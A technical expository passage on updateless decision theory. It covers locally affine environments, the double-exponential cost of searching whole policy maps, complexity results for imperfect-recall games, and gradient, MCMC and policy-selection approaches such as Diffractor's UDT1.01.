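Taylor concluded that an updateless agent acts like a causal decision theorist with these probabilities, plus some method to ensure that the resulting policy is globally optimal. The theorem does not supply that method. Taylor also left open how to extend the analysis to cases where the agent simulates its predictor and the boundary between agent and world is less clear.

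Agents that learn by trial and error can have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action in each state, in settings where rewards may depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate, it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, and its policy converges, then the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. In one of their games, the learner's opponent draws actions from the learner's own policy, and each player gets 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b and nothing otherwise. Always playing b is ratifiable, so a learner can settle there and get half the best payoff. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the best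 policy is not ratifiable, because the learner treats the prediction as fixed when it compares actions. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but that some learners never settle on one.

### Locally affine environments

Diffractor, a pseudonymous contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, looked for a class of environments in which something like the original rule might be enough. In this set-up, the agent makes observations from a set O and takes actions from a set A for n steps. Each input is a history h, the string of observations so far. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action a at each history h. The probability of the next observation may depend on the whole policy, since the environment may contain predictors.

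An environment is locally affine if, at every history h, the probability of each next observation o has the form

P(o | h, π) = c + Σ w(h′, a) · π(a | h′)

The sum runs over all histories h′ and actions a, and the numbers c and w can differ for each h and o. Changing the agent's behaviour at h′ has the same effect on the next observation at h whatever the agent does at other histories. Diffractor calls the environment strongly locally affine if the formula gives genuine probabilities for every policy. The weaker definition requires only that the numbers for the possible observations sum to one, so some could be negative.

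This restriction makes environments much shorter to describe. There are roughly |O|ⁿ histories, and each needs one formula for each of the |O| observations. Each formula has about |A|·|O|ⁿ weights, so the description takes about |A|·|O|²ⁿ⁺¹ numbers. Without the restriction, the description needs separate entries for each of about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, the restriction reduces the description from about 275 billion numbers to about 4,100.

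The weights also measure how much influence one decision has on another event. If there are two actions, and switching from one to the other at h′ raises the chance of some observation at h by three percentage points, then the influence of h′ on that observation is 0.03. In a strongly locally affine environment with two observations, the absolute influences of all histories on one observation at h can sum to no more than 1, because the sum equals the difference between two probabilities. These are the observation's probability when the agent chooses every action to make it as likely as possible and its probability when the agent chooses every action to make it as unlikely as possible. An environment in which the next observation is good only if the agent follows one particular policy at every history does not fit the definition. Neither does a single draw that pays only if all three responses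 are "high", because its probability is the product of three others.

Such products can still arise over several steps, as in Diffractor's Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns the agent 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the agent's own probability of fighting.

At each step the probabilities are affine, since the agent fights with probability p and then finds the monster unprepared with probability 1 − p. But the chance of both is p(1 − p), so the expected utility is

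0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. Never fighting is worth 1/2 and always fighting is worth nothing.

The Surprise Game has only one input, so an agent that can choose p directly gets 9/16 under either of Dai's rules. Diffractor's point was that affine probabilities do not make expected utility affine, and that in more elaborate versions the best action in one situation can depend on the policy in another. A version with two roads shows this. A fair coin sends the agent along the east road or the west road, and a monster waits on each. Each monster is prepared with the probability that the agent would fight on the *other* road. If the agent fights with probability a in the east and b in the west, its expected utility is

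0.5 + (a + b)/4 − ab

The best maps assign fighting to one road and the safe reward to the other, and are worth 3/4. An agent that treats the roads alike faces the Surprise Game again and gets at most 9/16, by fighting with probability 1/4 on each. At that point, changing its choice on only one road doesn't change its expected utility, so the map is locally optimal, even though every step in the problem is affine.

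Separate choices are exact in general only if expected utility is affine in the policy. For a deterministic policy, expected utility is then a constant plus one contribution from each response, the same additive form as in the urn. Diffractor accepted that most problems with predictors would not have this form and that finding the best policy would again mean comparing whole policies. He thought that would take too much computation and settled for methods that improve a policy in small steps and can stop at a local optimum.

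## The cost of searching over whole maps

An agent can list every map in a few lines for a small problem like counterfactual mugging. But when a problem has several steps, adding one more can turn a half-hour calculation into one that would take too long to finish in practice.

### Counting the maps

An agent with |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible responses has |Y|^|X| maps, because it can choose the response to each input independently. Dai's two-copy problem has 2² = 4 maps.

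In a problem with several steps, the inputs are histories, and the number of histories also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an agent acts, then makes one of two possible observations, and does this n times. It has one decision point before it observes anything, two possible ones after one observation, four after two, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1. With two actions available at each, there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) maps.

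| Steps | Decision points | Maps | Time to test all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 microseconds |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 0.13 milliseconds |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 63 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ | 292,000 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 3 × 10²⁹⁴ years |

Adding a step puts a new first decision before two copies of the old problem, one for each observation. This squares the number of maps and then doubles it, so a problem with 8 maps becomes one with 2 × 8² = 128 maps.

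These counts assume that a history contains only observations. If it also contained the agent's own earlier actions, the three-step problem would have 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and 2,097,152 maps instead of 128. The extra maps add little, because a deterministic agent can work out its earlier actions from its map and its observations. Each of the 128 original maps would have 16,384 versions, which differ only in how the agent responds after actions it never takes. These differences matter only if a predictor runs the agent on a history that includes those actions.

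The counts also leave out maps that randomise. If each response is a probability set to a whole percentage, the agent has 101 options at each decision point, and the three-step problem has about 10¹⁴ maps.

### The running time

Diffractor estimates that testing every map takes about

|A|^(|O|ⁿ) · T(n)

where |A| is the number of actions, |O| is the number of observations and T(n) is the time needed to find the expected utility of one map. Computer scientists call this growth double-exponential, because n appears in the exponent of an exponent.

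The estimate rounds the number of decision points up to |O|ⁿ. With two observations and two actions, this only doubles the number of maps. With ten observations and two actions, a two-step problem has 11 decision points and 2,048 maps, but the estimate gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The number of maps grows double-exponentially with n under either count.

T(n) can include a great deal of work. To value one map exactly, the agent has to find the probability of every complete history, multiply each probability by that history's utility and add up the results. Ten steps with two possible observations produce only 1,024 complete histories, compared with 9 × 10³⁰⁷ maps. But the environment may contain predictors, so each probability can depend on the whole map, and T(n) has to include calculating what the predictors would do. In Dai's version, it also includes the work of the mathematical intuition,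 and nobody can say how long that takes until that component is specified.

The agent could estimate a map's value by simulating runs. If utility lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 simulated runs give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many steps there are. Simulation shortens each evaluation but doesn't reduce the number of maps to evaluate.

An agent with long histories can avoid a double-exponential search if the environment contains no predictors and reacts only to the actions the agent has actually taken. The agent can then work backwards, picking the best action at each of the final decision points, then the best action one step earlier given those choices, and so on to the start. If its histories include its actions, the five-step problem has 341 decision points with two actions at each, so the agent evaluates 682 actions instead of searching 2.1 billion maps.

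This method fails when a predictor at one point reacts to what the agent would do at another. The best action at a final decision point may then depend on responses the agent has not yet chosen, including responses in histories that can no longer occur.

### How much the single-response rule saves

Under the original rule, the agent evaluates |A| responses for each input it meets. In a ten-step run with two actions, it makes 20 evaluations. Even if it met every history and stored its answers, it would need only 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 evaluations.

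These figures assume that the agent already has a definite prediction of its responses to all other inputs. Each candidate response, combined with that prediction, gives one complete map, which takes T(n) to evaluate. The mathematical intuition has to produce the prediction, and the count of 20 does not include that work.

If the agent is uncertain about its other responses, it has to average over them. The three-step problem has six other decision points, with 2⁶ = 64 combinations of responses. To average over these for each of two candidate responses, the agent has to value all 128 complete maps. In general, |A| candidates with |A|^(|X| − 1) combinations each make |A|^|X| maps. An agent that repeated this on every input would do more work than one that searched the maps once. The original rule then moves the work of the search into the agent's beliefs about itself.

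Choosing a single response takes less computation than searching over whole maps in additive problems, where the agent can fill in the other responses however it likes. In other problems, it can also take less if a few randomly chosen combinations of the other responses are enough to show which response is better, which depends on the problem.

An agent that follows the revised rule can search once and reuse the result. Suppose an agent meets the three-step problem many times and does not remember earlier runs. The whole-map search takes 128 evaluations in total. A single-response agent that already has its prediction, but does not save its answers, makes six evaluations per run, so it passes 128 on the 22nd run. With ten steps, the single-response agent would not reach the whole-map total in any realistic number of runs.

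### Storing the map

The agent must store the map it chooses. A complete table has one entry for every history, and with two actions each entry takes one bit. The ten-step table has 1,023 entries and fits in 128 bytes, although no computer could find it by searching every possible map.

Storage becomes a problem later than searching does, but it still grows exponentially. A 30-step table takes about 134 megabytes and a 40-step table about 137 gigabytes. A 100-step table would have about 10³⁰ entries, of which the agent would use only 100 in any one run.

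Many maps have descriptions much shorter than their tables. For example, "Repeat the last observation" fits on one line however many steps there are. But no encoding can shorten every map, because picking out one of 2¹⁰²³ possibilities takes 1,023 bits in the worst case. An agent whose best map has no pattern has to store the whole table or be able to recalculate it.

Dai's description allows the second option, since his agent works out the best map when an input arrives. Searching through every map takes little memory, because the agent needs to store only the map it is testing and the best one so far. If it keeps nothing between inputs, though, it has to repeat the search for each one.

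### Describing an environment that reacts to the map

Before it can search at all, the agent needs a description of how the environment would respond to each map. Without a restriction such as local affineness, this takes a separate number for every combination of history, map and next observation, or about

|O| · |O|ⁿ · |A|^(|O|ⁿ)

numbers. With two observations and two actions, the exact count for three steps is 7 × 128 × 2 = 1,792.

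A table like this has more entries than there are maps. In the three-step problem it has 14 numbers for each map, so an agent that has read the whole table has already done much of the work of testing every map. The search is therefore not especially slow relative to the length of such a table.

Diffractor complains that discussions of UDT skip over this difficulty. The agent chooses its map before it observes anything, so all of this information has to be in its prior, and usually nobody explains how it got there. Gathering data along the way, as an ordinary learner could, would not be enough, because a single run shows only how the environment responds to one map along one history, and the agent would need to know how it responds to all the others.

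The problems in Dai's posts avoid the difficulty because their world programs are short. Counterfactual mugging can be written in a few lines of code, which determine the result of every map. For programs like these, the length of the description no longer explains how much computation the search takes, and the agent may be able to use the program's structure to avoid testing every map.

### An environment that rewards a single map

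An agent that ignores this structure and only tests maps may test many of them before it finds the best one. In the three-step problem, for example, any one of the 128 maps could be the target, with a reward of 1 for exactly that map and 0 for any other.

Each failed test rules out one map, so after k failures any of the other 128 − k maps could be the target, with no evidence from the tests for one over another. Any fixed order puts some map last, so the search may need 127 tests. It never needs a 128th, because only one map is left by then. Testing the maps in random order takes about 64 tests on average. In the ten-step version, even 10²⁷ tests would have about a 1 in 10²⁸¹ chance of finding the target.

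The agent also can't approach the target gradually. A map that matches it at six of the seven decision points gets 0, the same as a map that matches it nowhere. Seven maps are one change away from the target. No single change improves the result of any of the other 120 losing maps, so they are all locally optimal.

The single-response rule appears to do much better here. Suppose the agent treats its other responses as fixed but unknown, and assigns probability 1/64 to each of their 64 combinations. On any input, the target's response is worth 1/64 and the alternative is worth 0, so the agent gives the target's response every time and gets the full reward.

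However, the agent has to find the one winning map among the 128 to learn which response is worth 1/64. If it tries both responses with only 10 of the 64 combinations, chosen at random, it has about a 16 per cent chance of seeing any difference between the responses. Otherwise both appear to be worth nothing, and the agent has to break the tie.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the agent knows. If its prior makes all 128 targets equally likely, every map has an expected value of 1/128, so the agent gains nothing by searching. If the world program contains the target as a written table, an agent that can read the program can copy it. The worst case applies to an agent that can learn about the environment only by submitting maps and seeing their values. This case cannot occur in locally affine environments.

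### Short descriptions of hard problems

Reading the program does not always help, because a short program can define the best map by conditions that are easy to check but hard to satisfy. A proof of this in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* translates directly into a problem for an updateless agent.

A world program has a list of conditions, each about three true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". It picks one condition at random and asks the agent for the values of that condition's three variables, one at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable and remembers nothing from earlier questions. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 if they do not.

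The inputs are the names of the variables, so a map gives every variable a value. The map's expected utility is the share of conditions it satisfies. A map with expected utility 1 exists exactly when some assignment of values satisfies every condition. With 50 variables and 200 conditions, the tree of everything that could happen has only 3,001 nodes, but there are about 10¹⁵ maps.

Deciding whether all the conditions can hold together is a standard problem called 3SAT, which is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and that a quick method for finding solutions would give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

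Results of this kind go back to Koller and Megiddo (1992), who studied games between two players with opposed interests. They proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. For players who forget nothing, they gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* covers one-player problems, in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy for a given game tree has an expected utility at or above a given target. This holds even if the player has only two actions per input, never meets the same input twice in a run, and faces a tree of depth four.

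The difficulty also arises in trees of depth three with a single input, if the player can meet that input more than once and can randomise, because it is hard to find the right probabilities for even one response. Dai's two rules make the same choice when there is a single input, so the single-response rule does not avoid this difficulty.

Settling for a nearly best map does not always make the search easier either. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that it is NP-complete to tell whether some strategy reaches the target value or every strategy falls short of it by at least ε, even for any fixed ε below 1/8. In the problem with conditions, an agent can get within 1/8 of a perfect score on average without searching. Random answers satisfy a condition on three different variables seven times out of eight, because only one of the eight possible sets of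 answers fails it.

### Finding a locally optimal map

A locally optimal map, one that no single change can improve, is often much easier to find. Each improving change raises the number of satisfied conditions by at least one, so with 200 conditions the agent can make at most 200 such changes. It has to try at most 50 variables before each change, so it reaches a locally optimal map after roughly 10,000 evaluations. That map may leave some conditions unsatisfied even when another map would satisfy them all.

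The table gives the single-player results that *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves or collects. Strategies may randomise. "Coarse precision" allows an error that shrinks like a fixed power of the size of the tree, while "fine precision" can require an exponentially smaller one.

| What the player looks for | Fine precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy that reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
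| A strategy that no change to one input's response improves | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| A strategy that passes the one-visit causal test | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

The results in the middle row assume a fixed limit on the number of actions per input, except for PLS-hardness, which holds without one. PLS and CLS are classes of problems in which a solution always exists and a search by successive improvements will reach one, though it may take exponentially many steps. Researchers believe CLS is the smaller class. The 2023 paper had proved that the causal version is CLS-hard, and that it is in CLS when there is a known lower bound on how often the player expects to meet any input she can meet.

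Coarse precision helps because the player can ignore tiny improvements. If every change must raise expected utility by more than ε, and utility lies between 0 and 1, she can make fewer than 1/ε changes. With ε at 0.01, she stops after at most 99. However, the expected utility of the strategy she reaches can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best strategy's. Restricting the search to stable strategies does not make it easier to find the best one, because every best strategy is stable, and the 2023 paper proves that this restricted search is also NP-hard.

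### Which kinds of forgetting make the search hard

Some problems with imperfect recall have fast exact solutions. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, study players who never meet the same input twice in a run. Such a player loses nothing by using a deterministic map, but finding the best one is NP-complete in general. The problem was already known to take polynomial time if the player forgets only her own earlier actions and never anything she learned from chance.

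Gimbert and colleagues extend this to problems that have only that kind of forgetting once the decisions are reordered. In their example, a team rolls a three-sided die numbered 0 to 2. Alice learns only whether the roll is 2, then chooses heads or tails. Bob then chooses heads or tails without seeing the die or Alice's choice. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. If the team is treated as a single player, that player knows whether the roll is 2 when Alice moves and has forgotten it when Bob moves.

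Neither Alice nor Bob sees the other's choice, so Bob could just as well go first. The team then forgets only what Bob chose. For each of Bob's two choices, the payoff is a sum over Alice's inputs, so the team can choose her response to each input separately. In a game of this form where Alice has 20 inputs, there are 2²¹ maps, or about 2.1 million, but the team can find the best one with 2 × 20 × 2 = 80 evaluations of single responses.

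An algorithm can check, in time proportional to the size of the tree, whether such a reordering exists. If none exists, Gimbert and colleagues can still convert the problem into an equivalent one of the easy kind, but the new tree may be exponentially larger. They construct a family of problems whose trees grow like n², while the smallest equivalent trees of the easy kind grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The fast algorithm then has to work through the larger tree, so the conversion saves no time in the worst case.

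Worst-case proofs do not show how often hard problems come up. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems of three types. In some, the agent could not tell a simulated test from the real event. In others, it searched a network for suitable candidates and had to forget the unsuitable ones. The rest had randomly generated trees and payoffs.

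Gurobi, a commercial solver, finished on only about 28 per cent of the problems. When it finishes, it guarantees a best strategy to within a small tolerance. It handled simulation problems with up to about 100,000 nodes and other problems with up to about 20,000. Methods that improve a strategy in small steps ran on trees with millions of nodes. On the problems that Tewolde and colleagues list individually, these methods found a best strategy every time the best value was known because Gurobi had finished.

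Those were the smaller problems, however. On a random problem with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi did not finish but found a strategy worth 1.00, the highest possible payoff, while the step-by-step methods typically stopped between 0.92 and 0.95. The step-by-step methods did better on a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, where they reached 8.54 and Gurobi reached only 6.41. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which all their step-by-step methods end up arbitrarily far below the best value.

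## Cheaper rules between the two

Searching over whole maps takes too long in all but small problems, and choosing one response at a time can leave the agent's instances uncoordinated. Diffractor (2024) looks for a rule between these two in *UDT1.01*, starting from methods that improve a map in small steps.

### Small steps from a baseline map

The agent starts with a baseline, which is a guess at how likely it is to give each response to each input. When it receives an input, it calculates how expected utility would change if it gave each response slightly more often on that input and kept to the baseline on all others. It shifts its guess slightly towards the response that helps most, then repeats the calculation from the new baseline. This is gradient ascent, where the gradient lists the slope of expected utility for each probability the agent could change.

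Any smooth problem looks additive near the baseline, so the agent can safely choose small changes to its responses separately.

In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the monster is prepared with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of fighting, and the slope is 0.5 − 2p. If the agent starts at p = 0.5 and changes p by a tenth of the slope at each step, p falls to 0.45, then 0.41, then 0.378, and approaches the best value, 0.25.

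In other problems, the steps may end at a map that is only locally optimal. Diffractor argues, based on how such methods perform in practice, that gradient ascent should usually find a good map because the space of maps has so many dimensions. The tests by Tewolde and colleagues support this expectation for their smaller problems. But extra dimensions do not always help. In a 101-input version of the game with payoffs of 2 for all-high and 1 for all-low, and with baseline probabilities drawn uniformly at random, the slope at any one input favours "high" only about 52 per cent of the time.

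### Computing the gradient once

Diffractor also proposes a simpler rule, in which the agent computes the gradient once and then, with certainty, gives the response that the gradient favours. In the Surprise Game, the agent fights if it estimates its chance of fighting at below 1/4, and takes the safe reward if its estimate is above 1/4.

This looks reckless, because a slope describes only small changes. Diffractor argues that accurate beliefs will correct the agent. It would always fight if it expected to fight less than a quarter of the time, and never fight if it expected to fight more often than that, so either expectation would be wrong. Over many such decisions, an accurate estimate has to stay near 1/4, and the agent has to fight about a quarter of the time.

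Suppose the agent estimates p from its own record, starting with one imaginary fight and one imaginary safe choice. If it takes the safe reward when the slope is zero, it plays safe three times, fights once, and repeats this pattern forever. Against monsters that are prepared a quarter of the time, regardless of the pattern, it averages 9/16, the best possible result. Monsters that noticed the pattern would be ready for every fight, and the agent's average would fall to 3/8, below the 1/2 it would get by never fighting.

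The agent therefore needs beliefs that would reflect any such pattern in its own behaviour. Diffractor hopes to get them from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including claims about what a program will do, before it can prove or refute them. *Logical Induction* treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. If the agent fought on every fourth decision, a trader could profit by betting on the pattern until the prices reflected it. The agent would then expect to fight on those decisions, and so would not fight.

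Diffractor compares this with how a logical inductor handles statements like "this statement has a probability below 1/4", whose probability settles near 1/4. The comparison makes convergence to a local optimum plausible, but Diffractor does not present that convergence as a theorem about the rule.

### The gradient in the two-copy problem

In Dai's problem, let p and q be the baseline probabilities that the agent returns A on "1" and "2", respectively. The slope of each copy's expected payoff with respect to its probability of returning A is 10(1 − 2q) on "1" and 10(1 − 2p) on "2". The table shows what happens if each copy computes its slope once and follows it.

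| p | q | Slope on "1" | Slope on "2" | Responses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | −2 | B and B | $0 |
| 0.61 | 0.6 | −2 | −2.2 | B and B | $0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | −2 | A and B | $10 |

When neither slope is zero, the copies succeed only if p and q are on opposite sides of one half. So the baseline must already favour one pairing of numbers with options. Nesov had hoped the mathematical intuition would supply such a bias, and using the gradient does not explain where it would come from.

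Repeated small steps can produce coordination even when the baseline probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose p starts at 0.61 and q at 0.6, and the agent changes each by a hundredth of its slope per step. Both probabilities fall at first, but the gap between them grows by 20 per cent each step. After 26 steps, the agent returns A on "1" and B on "2" for certain. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal and approach one half, where independent draws earn each copy $5 on average. Computing the gradient only once saves work but misses coordination that repeated steps would find.

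Learning from experience does not repair the one-gradient rule when p and q are equal. Suppose the agent starts with both estimates at 0.6 and updates them from its record as it meets the problem many times. Both copies return B until the estimates fall below one half, and then both return A. The estimates end up close to one half, as they would if the copies randomised independently, but the responses match every time, so the copies never win.

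Unequal payoffs can help the two copies choose different responses. In the variant that pays $10 for A on "1" and B on "2" but $6 for the reverse, the slopes are 10 − 16q and 6 − 16p. Even when p and q are both 0.6, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. But an agent that is certain it follows the $6 pairing will keep following it.

### Results that no map planned for

To use either gradient rule, the agent has to calculate slopes and expected utilities. The results affect its response, but its map has no entries for them. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if it cannot or did not. For example, a map can have an entry for rain but usually has none for a long calculation that puts the value of carrying an umbrella in the rain at 0.3.

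The agent could add these results to its inputs, but then it would have many more maps to compare. Suppose that in the three-step problem with 128 maps, the agent also sees an estimate with ten possible values before each action and remembers every estimate. It now has 10 + 200 + 4,000 = 4,210 decision points instead of 7, and the number of maps has 1,268 digits. The agent has to estimate how good these maps are to choose among them, which produces more results that none of the maps cover.

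An agent would also do worse if it ignored unplanned results. Suppose it can win $10 by correctly saying whether the millionth digit of π is odd or even. If it has to commit to an answer before it knows anything about the digit, its expected winnings are $5. If it can calculate the digit first, it wins $10. Choosing after learning is worth at least as much as choosing before, as long as how the agent chooses does not affect what it will learn or how well things go elsewhere.

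Counterfactual mugging does not meet that condition. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that calculates the digit and then updates on it will refuse to pay. An agent therefore benefits from acting on the results of some calculations and from committing itself before it does others.

Diffractor doubts that an agent can be updateless about everything it computes, and concludes that the agent will have to learn how to be updateless. At a minimum, the agent should use results it didn't plan for in a way that never does worse than a commitment that depends only on observations it can plan for.

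### What UDT1.01 claims

UDT1.01 applies the one-gradient idea to algorithms instead of responses. At each history, the agent's epistemic state contains its current estimates of expected utilities, its own behaviour and the effects of its actions. The agent could run various algorithms on this state to get an action. A metapolicy gives the probability that the agent runs each algorithm at each history.

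Diffractor claims that, for any metapolicy and any history, replacing a small share of what the agent runs at that history with UDT1.01 does at least as well as replacing the same share with any other algorithm.

This claim concerns small changes. In the two-copy problem, an agent that has settled on the $6 pairing cannot gain by changing its response to one number, so a rule could be the best small addition on each input and still leave the agent with $6 instead of $10. Diffractor also calls the assumptions behind the result concerningly strong and leaves a full discussion of them for later.

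When written out, UDT1.01 adds up four kinds of terms:

- Causal terms cover the ordinary effects of an action on the future. The agent evaluates them with its current beliefs.
- Retrocausal terms cover effects on past events that depended on a prediction of the action. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a predictor rescues someone from the desert only if it expects her to pay once she reaches town. In town, the agent evaluates this effect with the beliefs it had in the desert.
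- Acausal terms cover effects on possibilities that did not occur, such as the other side of the coin in counterfactual mugging. The agent evaluates them with the last beliefs it held before it knew which possibility was real.
- Correction terms allow for cases in which an earlier self expected a later self to misjudge the value of an action, because an early commitment has effects that a later choice lacks.

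For the retrocausal and acausal effects, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent self that could still have committed and had not yet seen the result. A later self would dismiss the event as over, and an earlier self would have preferred to wait for more information. The agent cannot use the beliefs of a self in another branch, because that self could not bind it. There may not even be a fact about what the agent would have believed if the digits of π were different.

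The correction terms are needed because waiting is not always better. The usual argument for waiting assumes that committing to an action now has no more value than the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This assumption fails against an opponent who can see a commitment but cannot predict a later choice. It also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be biased.

No term always overrides the others. If the causal effects turn out to be far larger than the earlier self expected, they can outweigh the reasons for keeping a commitment.

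### Keeping track of less

The agent can save work by recording how its actions affect expected utility but not which situations those effects pass through. Diffractor draws here on Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent plans for the worst case within a set of environments. When such an agent updates on a history, it keeps the probability of having reached that history and the expected utility from cases where the history does not occur.

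The same method works in counterfactual mugging. On seeing "heads", the agent keeps the probability of heads at one half. The tails side contributes 5,050 to its expected utility if it pays and 50 if it refuses. Paying is worth ½ × 0 + 5,050 = 5,050, and refusing is worth ½ × 100 + 50 = 100. These are the same values as before the toss, so the agent still pays.

Diffractor estimates that an agent tracking only effects on current expected utility needs about |A|·|O|ⁿ numbers over n steps, far fewer than a full description of a locally affine environment needs. For ten steps with two actions and two observations, the count falls from about 4.2 million to about 2,000. It still grows exponentially with n. Grouping similar situations could reduce it further, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to group them.

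A logical inductor would be a natural source for these estimates, but Diffractor could not use one directly in UDT1.01. An earlier self needs beliefs about the effects of its actions in every future situation, and 30 steps with two possible observations each give more than a billion situations. Diffractor found a way for an inductor to hold such beliefs implicitly, so that the agent could query them later, but this was still not enough to make the inductor work in UDT1.01.

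Diffractor planned *UDT1.01* as a sequence of ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025, the sequence's page on the AI Alignment Forum listed only the first five. In the first post, Diffractor says that the attempt to turn updateless decision theory into an algorithm did not quite succeed, although its basic outlines were visible.

### How long an early commitment lasts

An updateless agent may commit early, when it knows little, and regret it later. Diffractor uses influence measures to study when this happens. An influence measure lists how strongly the agent's action at each history affects the probability of one particular observation.

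Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching history h, and m(h) the influence of the action at h on the first observation. The action's ordinary consequences count roughly in proportion to μ(h), while its effect on the first observation counts in proportion to m(h). As a rule of thumb, an early commitment determines the action when m(h) is larger than μ(h). For instance, after ten fair coin tosses, each possible history has a probability of about 0.001. If the action at one of these histories has an influence of 0.03 on the first observation, that effect counts about thirty times as much as the ordinary consequences.

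In strongly locally affine environments, total influence is at most 1, which limits how often the agent has to defer to its earliest self. The expected number of visits to histories where m(h) is at least μ(h) equals the sum of μ(h) over those histories. That sum cannot exceed the sum of m(h) over the same histories, so it is at most 1, however long the run.

An unlucky agent may still defer forever. Suppose the influence is 1/2 at the history "heads", 1/4 at "heads, heads", and so on. The influence at each of these histories equals the history's probability, so an agent that keeps seeing heads never stops deferring. The expected number of visits to these histories is still only 1, because long runs of heads are rare.

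The rule of thumb leaves out influence on later observations, which also matters. Diffractor suggests looking at the ratio of influence to probability at each step of a history. If the average of this ratio tends to zero for every earlier event the agent might influence, the agent defers to its past selves less and less often.

The worst case is an environment in which the agent must follow one particular map everywhere or suffer a heavy loss. Suppose the prior gives this environment a 1 per cent chance, and one departure from the map loses 1,000 there, for an expected loss of 10. In an ordinary environment with fair coin tosses, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of about one in a thousand, so a gain available only after that sequence must exceed about 10,000 to justify departing. The required gain doubles with each further toss. Evidence that the agent is in an ordinary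 environment does not change this, because someone may only be imagining the history it observes, to test its map. Dai's whole-map rule has the same weakness.

### Random changes in practice rounds

Gradient methods cannot leave a locally optimal map, because no small change improves it. Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem about memoryless agents, found a method that can leave such a map by changing only one response at a time. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore options through random moves, arranged so that better options come up more often.

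Taylor treats the problem as a game with a shared payoff and many practice rounds. Here, each player can stand for one input. In each round, a shared random number selects one player, and everyone else repeats their last response. The selected player either keeps her last response or draws a new one at random, and she is less likely to draw a new one if the last payoff was high.

Suppose payoffs are never negative and the selected player draws again with probability e^(−αu), where u is the last payoff and α is a positive number. In the long run, the share of rounds the players spend at each map is proportional to e^(αu). At these shares, the higher frequency of a good map exactly offsets the lower chance of leaving it, so the players move between any two neighbouring maps equally often in each direction. Taylor proved that a large enough α brings the long-run average payoff as close as we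 like to the best possible.

In the two-copy problem with α at 0.5, the copies choose different options in about 99.3 per cent of rounds and average $9.93 each. Players using the method also escape from all-low in the three-input game. With α at 5, they take about 760 rounds on average to reach all-high, where they stay for about 44,000 rounds before anyone changes.

A larger α makes the players more likely to keep good maps but slower to leave mediocre ones. With α at 10, players at all-low would wait about 44,000 rounds for the first change. A commenter argued more generally that so little exploration would make the method hard to use. Taylor replied that the aim was a correct mathematical theory, even if it took exponential time to run.

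Each player needs only her last response, the last payoff and the shared random number, so nobody has to store or rank whole maps. But the players lose coordination on their first attempt. Dai's copies play once and cannot communicate, so they would have to simulate the practice rounds. If both ran the same simulation with the same random numbers and stopped after the same round, they would arrive at the same map, probably a winning one.

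Taylor's result does not hold for players with different payoffs. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma reacts to her own payoff, mutual cooperation eventually ends when one of them happens to defect. The other player then gets 0 and soon tries something else, while the defector gets 5 and has little reason to change. The players therefore spend most of their time in mutual defection.

### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

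In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) has the agent choose a whole policy but leave the details until it has thought for longer. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose the policy, which is a program that takes later beliefs and returns an action. It then runs the inductor for longer and gives the resulting beliefs to the program.

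A policy can be as simple as "take the action that the later beliefs rank highest", so the agent doesn't have to list a response to everything it might learn. An agent with 100 candidate policies evaluates 100 programs, however many input-output maps there are. The list has to grow as the agent gets more computing time, so that it eventually includes the best policy. But it has to grow slowly, because an agent with many poorly understood candidates will tend to pick one whose value it overestimates. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggests that an agent could gain a lot by making policies about a small number of key beliefs, though he could not say exactly how to choose them.

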